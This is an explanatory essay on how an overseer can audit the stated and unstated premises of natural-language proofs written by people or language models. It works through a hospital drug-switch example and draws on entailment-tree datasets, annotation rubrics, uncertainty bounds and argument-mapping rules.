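# Auditing the stated premises of explicit natural-language proofs

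## Premises, steps and the faults an audit looks for

An explicit natural-language proof is an argument, written in ordinary sentences by a person or a large language model, that shows which statements support which conclusion. The format is of most interest outside mathematics. A program can check each line of a formal mathematical proof, but no program can settle in that way whether a hospital should change a drug or a city should build a bridge, so someone has to read the argument and decide. This reader, called the overseer, may be a person or a weaker AI model, and may know much less about the subject than the model that wrote the argument. Auditing the stated premises means going through the statements the argument rests on and looking for any that are false, unsupported, missing or ambiguous.

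### Steps, validity and soundness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. A step is one conclusion together with the premises that the writer offers directly for it. Since the conclusion of one step can serve as a premise in the next, steps join into a tree. The root is the final conclusion, and the leaves are the statements for which the writer gives no argument.

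A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates the difference with an argument that every toaster can travel through time, because every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold can travel through time. The step is valid, but the premises are false, so the argument gives no evidence that toasters can travel through time. The opposite case is an argument that John Paul II must be a pope, because he lives at the Vatican and every pope lives there. The premises and the conclusion were all true in his lifetime, but the conclusion does not follow, because people who are not popes, such as Swiss Guards, also live there.

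An overseer has to check both the steps and the premises at the leaves of the proof tree, and a pass on one is no evidence about the other. If either check fails, the conclusion may still be true. John Paul II was a pope, however bad the argument for it. Likewise, an overseer who finds a fault in a model's argument for its advice has lost a reason to follow the advice but hasn't learned that the advice is wrong. A faulty premise also undermines the steps that depend on it. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, use the term "accumulation error" for a step that is correct in isolation but rests on a faulty premise from earlier in the chain.

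Few everyday arguments are valid, or meant to be. A trial on some patients makes it more likely that a drug will suit others but cannot guarantee it. Such arguments are usually judged by sufficiency, which means that the premises together give enough reason to accept the conclusion. Informal logicians also test each premise for relevance and acceptability, and *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) adapts these criteria for judging the output of language models. A step that is valid in ordinary logic stays valid whatever else the overseer learns, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls monotonicity, but a step that is merely sufficient can become insufficient when the overseer learns a new fact, such as that the drug harms the liver after two years of use. An audit of everyday arguments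 therefore has to check what the writer left out, even when every stated line is true.

### The hospital example

One small argument will serve from here on. A hospital asks a model whether to change the drug it gives for some common condition, and the model advises a switch from drug A to drug B:

- P1: In a trial, B caused fewer side effects than A.
- S1: So B is safer than A.
- P2: B costs no more than A.
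- P3: A hospital should use the safer of two drugs when it costs no more.
- C: The hospital should switch to B.

The tree has two steps. P1 supports S1, and then S1, P2 and P3 together support C. The leaves are P1, P2 and P3. (Take it that the two drugs work equally well. Otherwise P3 would recommend a sugar pill.) The argument reads smoothly, and it may contain four faults:

- A false premise: P1 may misreport the trial.
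- An unsupported premise: P2 has no source.
- An unstated premise: nothing on the list says that the trial's patients resemble the hospital's.
- An equivocation: "safer" means fewer side effects in S1 and lower overall risk in P3.

A false premise and an unsupported one call for different responses. If the trial report shows that B caused fewer side effects only among patients under forty, P1 is false as written and S1 loses its support. P2 may well be true, but the model has given the overseer nothing to check it against, so the sensible reply is to ask for a price list. P3 is a rule about what hospitals ought to do, so no trial could confirm it and it needs another kind of support. A premise like that can beg the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it requires an act of murder. Anyone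 who regards capital punishment as justified killing will reject the word "murder", so the premise assumes the point in dispute, even though it is stated openly and the step that uses it is logically valid.

The unstated premise is that the trial's patients resemble the hospital's. Suppose the trial enrolled healthy adults under sixty, while the hospital mostly treats people in their eighties with weak kidneys. P1 can then be true and S1 still fail for the people who will take the drug. Some omissions are harmless. "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" leaves out the premise that all bachelors are unmarried. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some logicians would want to add it, but its absence misleads no one. eCampusOntario's *The Problem of Missing Premises*, a chapter on informal logic, also distinguishes missing premises from assumptions in general. A missing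 premise fills a gap between what the writer states and what the writer concludes. Many other assumptions, such as that the reader knows what a side effect is, fill no gap.

The same chapter shows that one can close the gap in any argument by adding the sentence "if these premises are true, then so is this conclusion", which makes the argument valid. An audit that checked only whether steps were valid would therefore be very easy to pass. For example, the first step of the hospital argument becomes valid if one adds "If B caused fewer side effects than A in a trial, then B is safer than A". This gives the overseer no new information, and anyone who doubted the step will doubt the added sentence just as much.

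Equivocation is the use of one word or phrase in two senses, so that a step seems to follow when it does not. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "the end of life" to mean both the point where life stops, which is death, and the purpose of life, which is happiness, and concludes that death and happiness are the same thing. Equivocation on "safer" is harder to catch. Suppose that B gives fewer patients a rash or a headache than A does but destroys the liver of one patient in two thousand. If "safer" means "causes fewer side effects", S1 follows from P1, at least for patients like those in the trial, but P3 would require hospitals to count side effects and ignore how bad they are, which no doctor would accept. If "safer" means "carries less risk overall", P3 is reasonable but S1 no longer follows from P1. The argument therefore needs both senses to seem sound.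 Vagueness is a related fault. A vague premise may use its key term in one sense throughout, but the term has no fixed boundary, just as no particular number of hairs makes a beard.

Finding each fault also takes a different kind of reading. An overseer with the right documents can find a false or unsupported premise by reading one line at a time. To find the gap about the patients, the overseer has to compare P1 with S1 and ask what would have to be true for S1 to follow from P1. To notice the shift in "safer", the overseer has to compare how the first and second steps use the word.

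### From entailment trees to chains of thought

The format came out of research on question answering. Around 2020, systems that explained their answers usually showed a sentence or two of evidence without explaining how it led to the answer. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) wanted to show the whole line of reasoning, partly so that people could find the source of an error when an answer was wrong. They built EntailmentBank, the first dataset of multistep entailment trees. An entailment tree is a proof tree in which each conclusion should follow from the statements directly beneath it. They used "follow" loosely, to mean that a person would typically infer the conclusion from those statements.

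Three trained annotators wrote trees for 1,840 grade-school science questions. The trees contain 5,881 steps and average 7.6 statements each. A typical tree took about twenty minutes to write, and the whole dataset took about 600 paid hours. Dalvi and colleagues trained several models on it and tested them on three tasks. In the easiest task, the model received exactly the leaf sentences it needed and only had to assemble them. The best model produced a perfect tree 35% of the time on this task.

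Most of those leaves came from a curated collection of science facts, so their truth was hardly in doubt until models began to write their own premises. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, trained a model to propose premises for a candidate answer and found that it would produce some kind of proof even for a false one. One such proof concludes that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The step is valid, but the second premise is false. Their system therefore asks the model whether each premise is true and whether the step is valid, then multiplies the scores. If two premises and the step each score 0.9, the proof scores about 0.73, and a low score for any one premise lowers the total. The total therefore estimates the proof's soundness as well as its validity, but the scores are the model's own, so a model that gave a high score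 to "animals have six legs" would pass the rabbit proof. Tafjord and colleagues use the word "proof" only for convenience, since their trees carry none of the guarantees of formal deduction.

By then there was a method that needed far less than 600 hours of annotation. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a large model would write out intermediate reasoning before its answer if the prompt contained a few worked examples. They called this free-form reasoning a chain of thought. With eight examples, Google's PaLM 540B reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. The method needed no training set, and Wei and colleagues named the cost of collecting good written rationales as a drawback of earlier methods. But a chain of thought doesn't mark which sentences rest on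 which, so the reader has to work that out.

Later models, trained to reason at length before answering, produce reasoning that resembles a tree even less. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers commonly viewed reasoning traces as entailment graphs until such models arrived. Such a graph records which statements follow from which, but not where a model makes a plan, doubts a result or goes back and starts again. The traces are also much longer. On competition mathematics, QwQ-32B, one of the models in the study, averaged about 456 segments of reasoning per problem, compared with seven or eight statements in an EntailmentBank tree. Lee and colleagues also found that most of the erroneous steps in these long traces play no part in deriving the final answer. An overseer who hunted down every false sentence would spend much of the effort on statements that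 did not matter, which is a reason to want a short list of the premises that do.

### Where premise lists come from now

Researchers now get such a list either by requiring the model to state it as it answers or by extracting it from the text afterwards.

*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) requires the model to fill in a proof tree, a structured form in which each claim cites the premises and earlier claims that support it. Current models have little difficulty with the form. The output was still unusable after one retry in only 2 of 4,085 runs. But the form did little for accuracy. On ProverQA, a benchmark of hard logic problems, five models averaged 65.0% with both an ordinary chain of thought and the proof tree. The average rose to 78.8% after a theorem prover (a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from formal premises) checked the individual steps and the system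 used those that passed to revisit answers the model had left as uncertain. These figures measure how often the models were right, not how well a reader finds faults, but they are a reason not to credit the layout with gains that came from the checking.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires more of each step. The step must give its premises and conclusion and, separately, the implicit assumptions and background knowledge it relies on, such as that a father is a parent. The claim about the patients in the hospital argument would belong among these assumptions, though a model might not include it. *LogicTrack* also checks each step before the model goes on to the next, because a user may act on a flawed argument before a later check finds the flaw.

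Extraction works on any chain of thought, including one that was not written to be audited. Mukherjee and colleagues ask a language model which earlier sentences a given step needs, and *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes much the same request. The resulting list can include only what the chain states, so other methods try to account for missing premises. In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) have a model supply them from the source document or from common sense. The procedure in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) inserts a placeholder where a derivation needs a premise that the text lacks.

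Either route gives the overseer something like the five lines about drugs A and B. How easily a reader can spot each of the four faults from those lines depends on the fault and on the reader. A pharmacist with the trial report open can see that P1 misstates it, but a hospital board member who has never seen the report will find P1 plausible. Anyone who looks for a source for P2 should notice that it is missing. No line mentions the patients, so a reader has to think of them unprompted. Because "safer" is an ordinary word, a specialist may pass over it as readily as a novice.

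## Checking whether stated premises are true and supported

The audit can start with the listed premises, which are P1, P2 and P3 in the hospital argument. Informal logicians judge such premises by relevance, acceptability and sufficiency, criteria that Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed in 1977. A premise is relevant if its truth makes a difference to whether the conclusion is true. It is acceptable if it is worthy of belief. The premises are sufficient, as before, if together they give enough reason to accept the conclusion.

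Relevance depends on the step in which a premise appears. P2, the claim about price, is relevant to C but not to S1, because B could cost ten times as much as A and be no less safe. Relevance also comes in degrees. In an example from Weir and colleagues, the fact that the earth has oxygen has some bearing on whether birds can fly, since birds breathe it, but much less than the fact that birds have wings.

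Sufficiency has no fixed threshold. Blair called it a placeholder for whatever standard suits the situation, and a hospital choosing a drug for thousands of patients should ask for more evidence than someone choosing a brand of sticking plaster. Sufficiency also presupposes the other two criteria, so a verdict of "insufficient" doesn't identify whether the cause is a false premise, an irrelevant one or a gap in the argument, which the overseer needs to know.

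### Why truth and support need separate scores

The pope argument had true premises that did not support its conclusion, and the toaster argument was valid but had false premises. Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023) built a dataset, *BaRDa*, to measure how well models detect each kind of fault. It contains 3,000 steps, with one label for the truth of each statement and another for whether the conclusion reasonably follows. One invalid step concludes that armor conducts electricity because armor is made of metal and metal conducts heat. Every statement in it is true, but neither premise is about electricity. The earlier Entailer system had a model judge truth and validity separately, and users judged that over 70% of its proofs clearly showed how the answer followed. Clark and colleagues also used Entailer to produce bad steps by having it argue for wrong answers, since a step with a false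 conclusion must either have a false premise or be invalid.

GPT-4 labeled 87.1% of the statements and 79.2% of the steps correctly, but its accuracy on steps varied widely. When every statement in a step was true, GPT-4 was right on 92.1% of valid steps but only 42.1% of invalid ones, like the argument from heat to electricity, so it accepted more than half of those invalid steps. On invalid steps that contained a false statement, it was right 90% of the time. GPT-4 seems to have treated the truth of the statements as a sign that the conclusion followed from them. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

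Newer systems have largely overcome this bias in one narrow setting. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a shared test of 960 syllogisms, short arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". The organizers balanced the set so that believable arguments were no more likely to be valid than unbelievable ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached 96.3% accuracy with a small model trained on syllogisms that used abstract placeholders instead of real things. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) achieved a perfect score by translating each syllogism into its standard form and checking whether that form was one of the 24 valid ones.

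An overseer can also replace terms with placeholder letters. "X is made of M, M conducts H, so X conducts E" is plainly a bad argument. But this only works for steps that are meant to be valid. Whether fewer side effects in a trial are a good reason to call a drug safer depends on what "side effects", "trial" and "safer" mean, and replacing those words with letters would remove the information the overseer needs.

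### A rubric for everyday steps

Without a table of valid forms, someone has to judge whether the premises are good enough. Some readers want a deduction, while others let common sense fill the gaps. Weir and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric to make these judgments more consistent, and used it in 2024 to build RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment).

Each of its roughly 1,000 items is a single step, with a conclusion and two or three premises that GPT-4 or ChatGPT proposed for it. About a quarter concern grade-school science, and the rest come from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The conclusions are correct answers, intermediate claims on the way to a correct answer, or tempting wrong answers.

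The annotators first scored each premise from 1 to 5 for relevance and redundancy, and in the science items for factuality as well. A premise is irrelevant if removing it would make no difference even when one considers it alone, and redundant if removing it makes no difference while the other premises stay. They then scored the whole step from 1 to 5 for sufficiency, with a list of more than thirty conditions to guide them. For instance:

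- If a premise scores 2 or lower for factuality or relevance, the step can score at most 3.
- If the step has two faults, such as an irrelevant premise and missing information, it can score at most 2.
- If the only gap is something that a ten-year-old would fill in from the question, the step can still score 4.

A score of 4 or 5 counts as a pass. One step that failed, with a score of 2, argued that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises are that changes in the canyon's landscape include becoming wider, that erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. All three got full marks for factuality, and the conclusion is the correct answer. But none of the premises connects erosion to the widening, and the third adds almost nothing. The argument would be just as good with "folding", one of the wrong answer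 choices, in place of erosion, because folding also changes landscapes.

Only 27% of the steps passed. In 49% at least one premise was irrelevant, and in 36% at least one was redundant. Among the science items, where the annotators checked facts, 28% had a false premise. The steps were candidates from the middle of a search, including attempts to support wrong answers, and a finished system would have discarded many of them. The figures therefore don't measure how often the arguments GPT-4 gave its users were bad, but they do show how often a plausible-looking list of premises from a model of that period contained something useless or false.

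In the science half of RDTE, no step supporting a wrong answer passed, but some did in the HotpotQA half. The annotators had not checked the facts in that half, because few readers would know details such as an actor's birth year. A step with invented facts could therefore pass as long as those facts, if true, would be enough to support its conclusion. An overseer who skips the fact check for the same reason risks the same error.

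Annotators agreed more often when they used the rubric. The RDTE annotators agreed on 79% of items before discussing their disagreements, compared with 70% in an earlier collection of Entailer's steps and 61% in one of steps by GPT-3. In both earlier collections, annotators were asked little more than whether the reasoning went wrong. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.53 with the rubric, against 0.34 and 0.31 for the earlier collections. But the four RDTE annotators had co-written the paper and practiced together while drawing up the conditions, so the rubric may not explain all of the difference. Most of their disagreements came from one annotator overlooking a condition or a flaw, which is a good reason to have a second reader.

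Annotators can also agree and still be wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that most people, including experts, are prone to systematic errors in reasoning. If a dataset counts a step as good because people think it is, a model can earn a high score by copying their mistakes. The risk seems greater for BaRDa, where many labels were the majority vote of three crowdworkers, than for RDTE, where annotators had to find specific faults. Neither dataset has an independent standard to check its labels against.

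### How well models apply the rubric

GPT-4 was too lenient when given the same rubric and some worked examples. On the science items, it passed 90% of the steps that the annotators had passed, but the annotators agreed with only 55% of its passes. On HotpotQA, they agreed with 49%. The rubric still helped, because with BaRDa's simpler instructions they agreed with only 40% of its passes on science and 43% on HotpotQA.

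Weir and colleagues then had GPT-4 score tens of thousands of further steps and trained smaller models on the results. One of these, a version of the RoBERTa language model, was stricter than GPT-4. On science, 68% of the steps it accepted were good, but it also rejected 43% of the good steps. This tradeoff is sensible for a filter, because accepting a bad step can undermine every conclusion that depends on it.

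They used such models in TREEWISE, a program that builds proof trees by working backwards from a conclusion. It generates many sets of premises for the conclusion, discards those that a filter classifies as inadequate, and repeats the process on each remaining premise until it finds documents, such as Wikipedia passages, that support the leaves. With the newly trained filters, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.2% on science questions with Wikipedia as the source, and from 46.1% to 51.3% on HotpotQA. Tree quality also rose by three or four points out of 100, but this is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy because GPT-4 graded the trees and had also been used to train the filters.

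All these scores are for models from 2023. There appear to be no published RDTE results for models from 2025 or 2026, and tests of newer models measure something slightly different. Gupta (2026), in *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, tested o4-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, among others, on entailment trees, but scored each tree by how closely it matched a human-written one. The premises were supplied and known to be relevant, so the models had no bad ones to reject. *LSR-Ben* (2026) is closer to an audit, because it tests whether a model can find the earliest faulty step in a piece of scientific or logical reasoning, and it classifies factual errors separately from logical ones. GPT-4's leniency is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would perform, and a hospital that wanted to use one as an auditor would have to test it on steps with known faults.

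### Where each premise comes from

If the model labels each premise with its source, the overseer knows where to check it. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) has a model list what it needs to answer a question and mark each item as given, inferred or missing. Practical advice also relies on common knowledge, which needs its own label.

| Label | Example | What the overseer has to check |
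|---|---|---|
| Given | P1, from the trial report | That the report supports the claim as worded, and that the trial was a good one |
| Inferred from earlier steps | S1, from P1 | The step that produced it and the premises beneath that step |
| Common knowledge | "Older patients clear many drugs more slowly" | That people who know the subject would agree, and that it applies here |
| None | P2, on price | Nothing until the model supplies a source |

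"Common knowledge" is the easiest of these labels to abuse. A pharmacist knows that older patients clear many drugs more slowly, but a board member may not, and a model could attach the same label to a claim that no pharmacist would accept. If the overseer can't tell these two kinds of claim apart, the label doesn't help, and the overseer should treat the premise as unsourced.

The model also produces the labels, so in *Audit-of-Understanding* a second pass judges every item afresh, regardless of its label. An item counts as supported only if the question states or clearly implies it, and the final answer may use only supported items. When something essential is missing, the model gives a conditional answer or explains why it can't give an exact one. In the hospital example, the conditional answer would be "switch to B if it costs no more than A", which is more honest than the original advice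 and shows the board what to find out.

Abdaljalil and colleagues report gains of up to 30% on the word problems of GSM8K. But a word problem contains nearly all the facts needed to solve it. Neither a trial nor a price list appears in the hospital's question, so the same rule would reject P1 as well as P2. Outside mathematics the auditor needs documents to check against, and VERICOT, which supplies missing premises, includes checks against a source. The auditor can also wrongly reject a supported premise, so that someone has to fetch a document unnecessarily, or wrongly accept an unsupported one. The second mistake is usually worse, because the unsupported premise then reaches the overseer marked as approved.

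### Premises about what ought to be done

None of the labels fits P3, the premise that a hospital should use the safer of two drugs when it costs no more. The board could find the rule in its own policy, but that would show only that the hospital had adopted it. RDTE does not help with such premises either, because its annotators scored science premises for factuality and left acceptability out of the HotpotQA items.

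Weir and colleagues note that when no fact can settle a claim, its acceptability can mean that the person making the argument and the person receiving it both accept it in that context. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) asks model judges separately whether a premise is rationally worthy of being believed and whether the argument would be acceptable to its audience. If P1 misreports the trial, it is false even if everyone on the board accepts it. For P3, though, the board's agreement is a large part of what the argument needs.

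Agreement with P3 counts for more if people still agree after considering a few cases. Suppose B causes one headache fewer per ten thousand patients, and a switch would mean retraining every nurse. Taken literally, P3 still implies that the board should switch, as long as B itself costs no more. Most boards would refuse, and would then want to rewrite P3 to require a worthwhile difference in safety and to count the cost of switching. The overseer should also ask whose agreement counts. If the decision is the board's, the overseer's own opinion of P3 is irrelevant. Patients who will take the drug may also weigh a small risk of liver damage against frequent headaches differently from the board.

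### When every premise looks safe

An overseer who has checked each premise will usually be left with some doubt about each. There is a simple limit on how much doubt can reach the conclusion. Call the uncertainty of a statement the probability that it is false, so that a statement with a probability of 98% has an uncertainty of 2%. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

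U(C) ≤ U(P1) + U(P2) + … + U(Pn)

This result is usually associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Suppes with establishing it first, in 1966. It holds because a valid argument's conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false, and the chance that at least one premise is false is never greater than the sum of their separate chances of being false. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates this with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, that lie lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. They must overlap by at least 0.7. Similarly, if two premises have probabilities of 90% and 80%, the probability that both are true is at least 70%.

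If a valid argument has twelve premises, each 98% likely to be true, its conclusion could be as little as 76% likely, because the premises' uncertainties add up to 12 × 2% = 24%. The chance that at least one premise is false is the full 24% if no two are ever false together, and about 21.5% (1 − 0.98¹²) if they are independent. If all twelve come from one report and are either all true or all false, the chance is only 2%, but the whole argument then depends on that report.

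So an overseer can find nothing to object to in any premise, and the conclusion can still have nearly a one-in-four chance of being wrong. With fifty premises at 98%, the bound on the chance of error reaches 100%, so the argument guarantees nothing about the conclusion. The standard extreme case is a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. For each ticket, it is almost certain that the ticket won't win, but the conclusion that no ticket will win is false.

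A writer who packs twelve claims into three long sentences still has twelve chances of being wrong, and the overseer has a harder time seeing them, so a shorter list of premises is not necessarily safer. It is better to work back from the confidence that the decision requires. For a conclusion to be at least 95% likely, the uncertainties of twelve premises can add up to no more than 5%, or about 0.4% each on average. If eleven of them are already very safe and one is at 85%, nearly all the remaining effort should go to that one.

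Extra evidence also helps if it lets the conclusion hold when some of the premises are false. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report that they are Democrats. A single wrong report can make it false that exactly 629 are Democrats, but at least 600 are Democrats even if 29 of the 629 reports are wrong. In the hospital example, a second trial that would support S1 without the first gives similar protection. If each trial has a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that both are is at most 10%, and it is 1% if their errors are independent. RDTE's rubric would mark down such a premise as redundant, because proving a point twice wastes a search program's time, but an overseer should welcome it.

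Most everyday steps are not valid, so the bound must also include, for each step, the chance that its premises are true and its conclusion false. Suppose P1 has an uncertainty of 2%, and there is a 10% chance that P1 is true but B is no safer for this hospital's patients. The uncertainty of S1 is then at most 12%. If P2 has an uncertainty of 5%, the probability that the case for switching fails is at most 17% for a board that accepts P3 and uses "safer" in one sense throughout. P3 gets no number because Adams and Levine restrict their results to factual statements.

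The scoring methods described so far treat this accumulation differently. Entailer multiplies its scores, which is right if the errors are independent. TREEWISE's measure of tree quality uses the score of the weakest step, on the principle that an argument is only as strong as that step. Its scores are ratings rather than probabilities, but the principle overrates long arguments, since an argument with twelve steps that each hold 98% of the time can hold as little as 76% of the time.

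The percentages are the least secure part of the calculation. *Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) describes a system that estimates the likelihood of each claim from evidence it retrieves, but an overseer working by hand has to guess. Edgington defends such numbers as a useful idealization but warns against results that depend on small differences between them. Few people could say whether a premise about drug prices was 98% or 95% likely to be true, yet with twelve premises that difference moves the bound from 24% to 60%.

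## Finding unstated premises with the rules of argument mapping

The last example gave the step from P1 to S1 a 10% chance of failing even if P1 is true. That 10% reflects the step's unstated premises, and an overseer who doesn't know what they are can only guess at the number. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. According to Austhink's *Hidden Premises* (2006), part of an online course from a maker of argument-mapping software, most everyday arguments are enthymemes, often because the missing premise is too obvious to mention. The same course teaches simple rules for finding the premise when it isn't obvious. The rules require almost no knowledge of the subject, so they should be useful to an overseer who knows less than the model, but they don't reveal every gap.

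### Argument maps and co-premises

An argument map is a diagram with the conclusion at the top and lines down to the claims that support it. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, tell students to put one complete sentence in each box and to keep words like "because" out of the boxes. A box with "because" in it contains two claims and a step between them that the map doesn't show. The five lines of the hospital argument already roughly meet this standard.

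A map also distinguishes co-premises, which support a conclusion only when combined, from reasons that support it independently. Co-premises hang from a single line. "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" are co-premises, because neither implies "Socrates is mortal" without the other. Twardy reports in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* that the most common mistake among students was to draw co-premises as separate reasons, which wrongly implies that each supports the conclusion without the other.

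In the hospital argument, S1, P2 and P3 are co-premises for C. If B costs more than A, the other two premises give the board no reason to switch. A second trial of the two drugs, by contrast, would be a separate reason for S1. Mappers put brackets around any premise they supply themselves, so that readers can tell the writer's claims from the auditor's.

### The rules, applied to the trial

Austhink's *Summary* (2006) gives these rules for a simple argument, meaning one conclusion with a single reason for it:

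- The Golden Rule: every simple argument has at least two co-premises.
- The Rabbit Rule: any significant term in the conclusion must also appear in a premise.
- The Holding Hands Rule: any significant term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion must also appear in another premise.

Twardy credits the Rabbit and Holding Hands rules to Neil Thomason. The Rabbit Rule is named after the conjuror's rabbit, which can only come out of the hat if someone put it in. The Holding Hands Rule is needed because the Rabbit Rule alone allows premises that are unrelated to each other. For the conclusion "Socrates is mortal", the premises "Socrates is a man" and "all elephants are mortal" satisfy the Rabbit Rule because they contain both "Socrates" and "mortal", but they break the Holding Hands Rule because "man" and "elephants" each appear only once.

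The step from P1 to S1 runs: in a trial, B caused fewer side effects than A, so B is safer than A. It has one stated premise, so by the Golden Rule at least one is missing. The conclusion mentions A, B and "safer". P1 contains A and B but not "safer", so by the Rabbit Rule the missing premise must contain "safer". P1 also has "trial" and "fewer side effects", which don't appear in S1, so by the Holding Hands Rule the missing premise must contain those as well. The obvious sentence that ties all of these together is:

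- H1: A drug that causes fewer side effects than another in a trial is safer than the other.

The rules give the words that a missing premise needs, but someone still has to write the premise. According to Austhink's *Using the Rabbit Rule* (2006), a poorly chosen premise can create as many problems as it solves, because any new term it introduces must also be tied to the rest of the argument. H1 introduces the word "drug", so a very strict mapper would add the premise that A and B are drugs.

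Writing H1 down gives the overseer a specific claim to dispute. A reader who felt uneasy about the step can now see that H1 counts side effects but ignores their severity, and that a drug that prevents a rash but occasionally causes liver failure would be a counterexample.

The rules also expose a gap in the other step. C is that the hospital should *switch* to B, but P3 is about which drug a hospital should *use*, and switching isn't in any premise. The two words differ for a hospital that already uses A, because switching has costs, such as retraining the nurses. Most readers would treat them as equivalent here, as they would be for a new hospital with no drugs in stock.

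The rules are easy to apply in principle. Twardy remarks that any twelve-year-old could check a map by circling the matching words. Yet Twardy's students were bright and knew the Rabbit Rule by heart, and they still often failed to use it for the first half of the semester. The premise they left out was usually the one the argument depended on most. Twardy attributes this to people filling in missing premises in their heads without noticing. Violations were much easier to see in someone else's map. If that is right, an overseer has an advantage over the writer, though this is a teacher's impression that Twardy did not test.

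### Gaps that no word gives away

With H1 on the list, the first step passes all three rules. But the list still has no premise about whether the trial's patients resemble the hospital's, because the rules only compare words and neither P1 nor S1 contains a word for patients.

Twardy maps an argument with nearly the same gap. A newspaper editorial argues that Australia should set up safe injecting rooms for heroin addicts, because such rooms have cut deaths in other countries. The map includes the unstated premise that Australia is relevantly like those countries. The rules do help here, because the stated premise mentions "other countries" and the conclusion mentions Australia, and each term needs a match elsewhere in the argument.

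An auditor can get the same help by rewriting the hospital's lines more fully before applying the rules:

- P1: In a twelve-week trial on healthy adults under sixty, B caused fewer side effects than A.
- S1: So B is safer than A for this hospital's patients.

Now "healthy adults under sixty", "twelve-week" and "this hospital's patients" all lack partners. The auditor has to connect them with a premise such as "a drug that causes fewer side effects in healthy adults over twelve weeks is also safer for frail people in their eighties who take it for years", which few doctors would accept. The rewriting depends on facts from the trial report, however, so an auditor who has just the model's five lines can only notice that P1 doesn't identify who was in the trial, and ask.

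The rules can also miss an assumption when a word is used in more than one sense. "Side effects" passes because it occurs in both P1 and H1, but in P1 it can only mean the side effects that the trial recorded. A trial that stopped after twelve weeks would have missed liver damage that takes two years to appear. "Safer" also has two senses and passes for the same reason. Twardy's favorite illustration is the argument that a crust of bread is better than nothing, nothing is better than a thick juicy steak, and so a crust of bread is better than a steak.

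A step can also pass the rules without being valid. If the auditor adds "a drug that is safer than another will cause fewer side effects in a trial" instead of H1, the premise contains exactly the right terms, but its implication runs in the wrong direction. S1 doesn't follow from it and P1, just as "all dogs have four legs" doesn't show that a four-legged animal is a dog. Twardy points out that even "Socrates is mortal", offered as a reason for itself, satisfies the Rabbit and Holding Hands rules.

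To find premises that the wording doesn't reveal, the auditor has to think about the subject. One way is to suppose that P1 is true but S1 is false, and explain how that could happen. Perhaps the hospital's patients are older than those in the trial, the trial was too short, it used a lower dose, or B reacts badly with another medicine that the hospital's patients take. The negation of each explanation is an assumption the step depends on.

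Lists of standard questions can prompt such explanations. *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* (Hoffmann and Catrambone, 2023) describes a collection by Walton, Reed and Macagno that gives critical questions for each of sixty common forms of argument. For an argument that relies on someone's word, the questions are whether that person is in a position to know, is honest, and really made the claim. Hoffmann and Catrambone doubt that such a collection could ever be complete, and point out that it is hard to remember so many forms or to decide which one fits. An overseer who reads arguments about drug trials every week could still write a short list of questions for those.

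### Choosing what to put in the gap

H1 is one of many sentences that would close the gap between P1 and S1. Three candidates illustrate the choice:

| Added premise | Does S1 then follow? | What the overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| If B caused fewer side effects than A in a trial, then B is safer than A | Yes | Nothing beyond the original step |
| H1, the same claim about all drugs | Yes | Whether any drug is an exception |
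| The trial's patients resembled the hospital's, and the trial was long enough to reveal serious harms | No, but P1 becomes a much better reason for it | The trial report and the hospital's records |

The sentence in the first row is the bare conditional, the trivial filler described earlier. It passes all three mapping rules because it contains every term in the step.

Every premise that makes the step valid implies the bare conditional, because if P1 and the new premise together guarantee S1, the new premise alone guarantees that S1 is true if P1 is. So no such premise can be more likely to be true than the bare conditional. The bare conditional, read only as a denial that P1 is true and S1 false, is exactly as doubtful as the step it replaces, so adding it moves the doubt from the step to a premise without reducing it. With the earlier figures, the step becomes valid and has two premises,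 with uncertainties of 2% and 10%, and the uncertainty of S1 is still at most 12%.

Because H1 covers all drugs, a single exception refutes it, so it is almost certainly false. An argument that rests on H1 therefore does not guarantee that S1 is true, though S1 is as likely as before.

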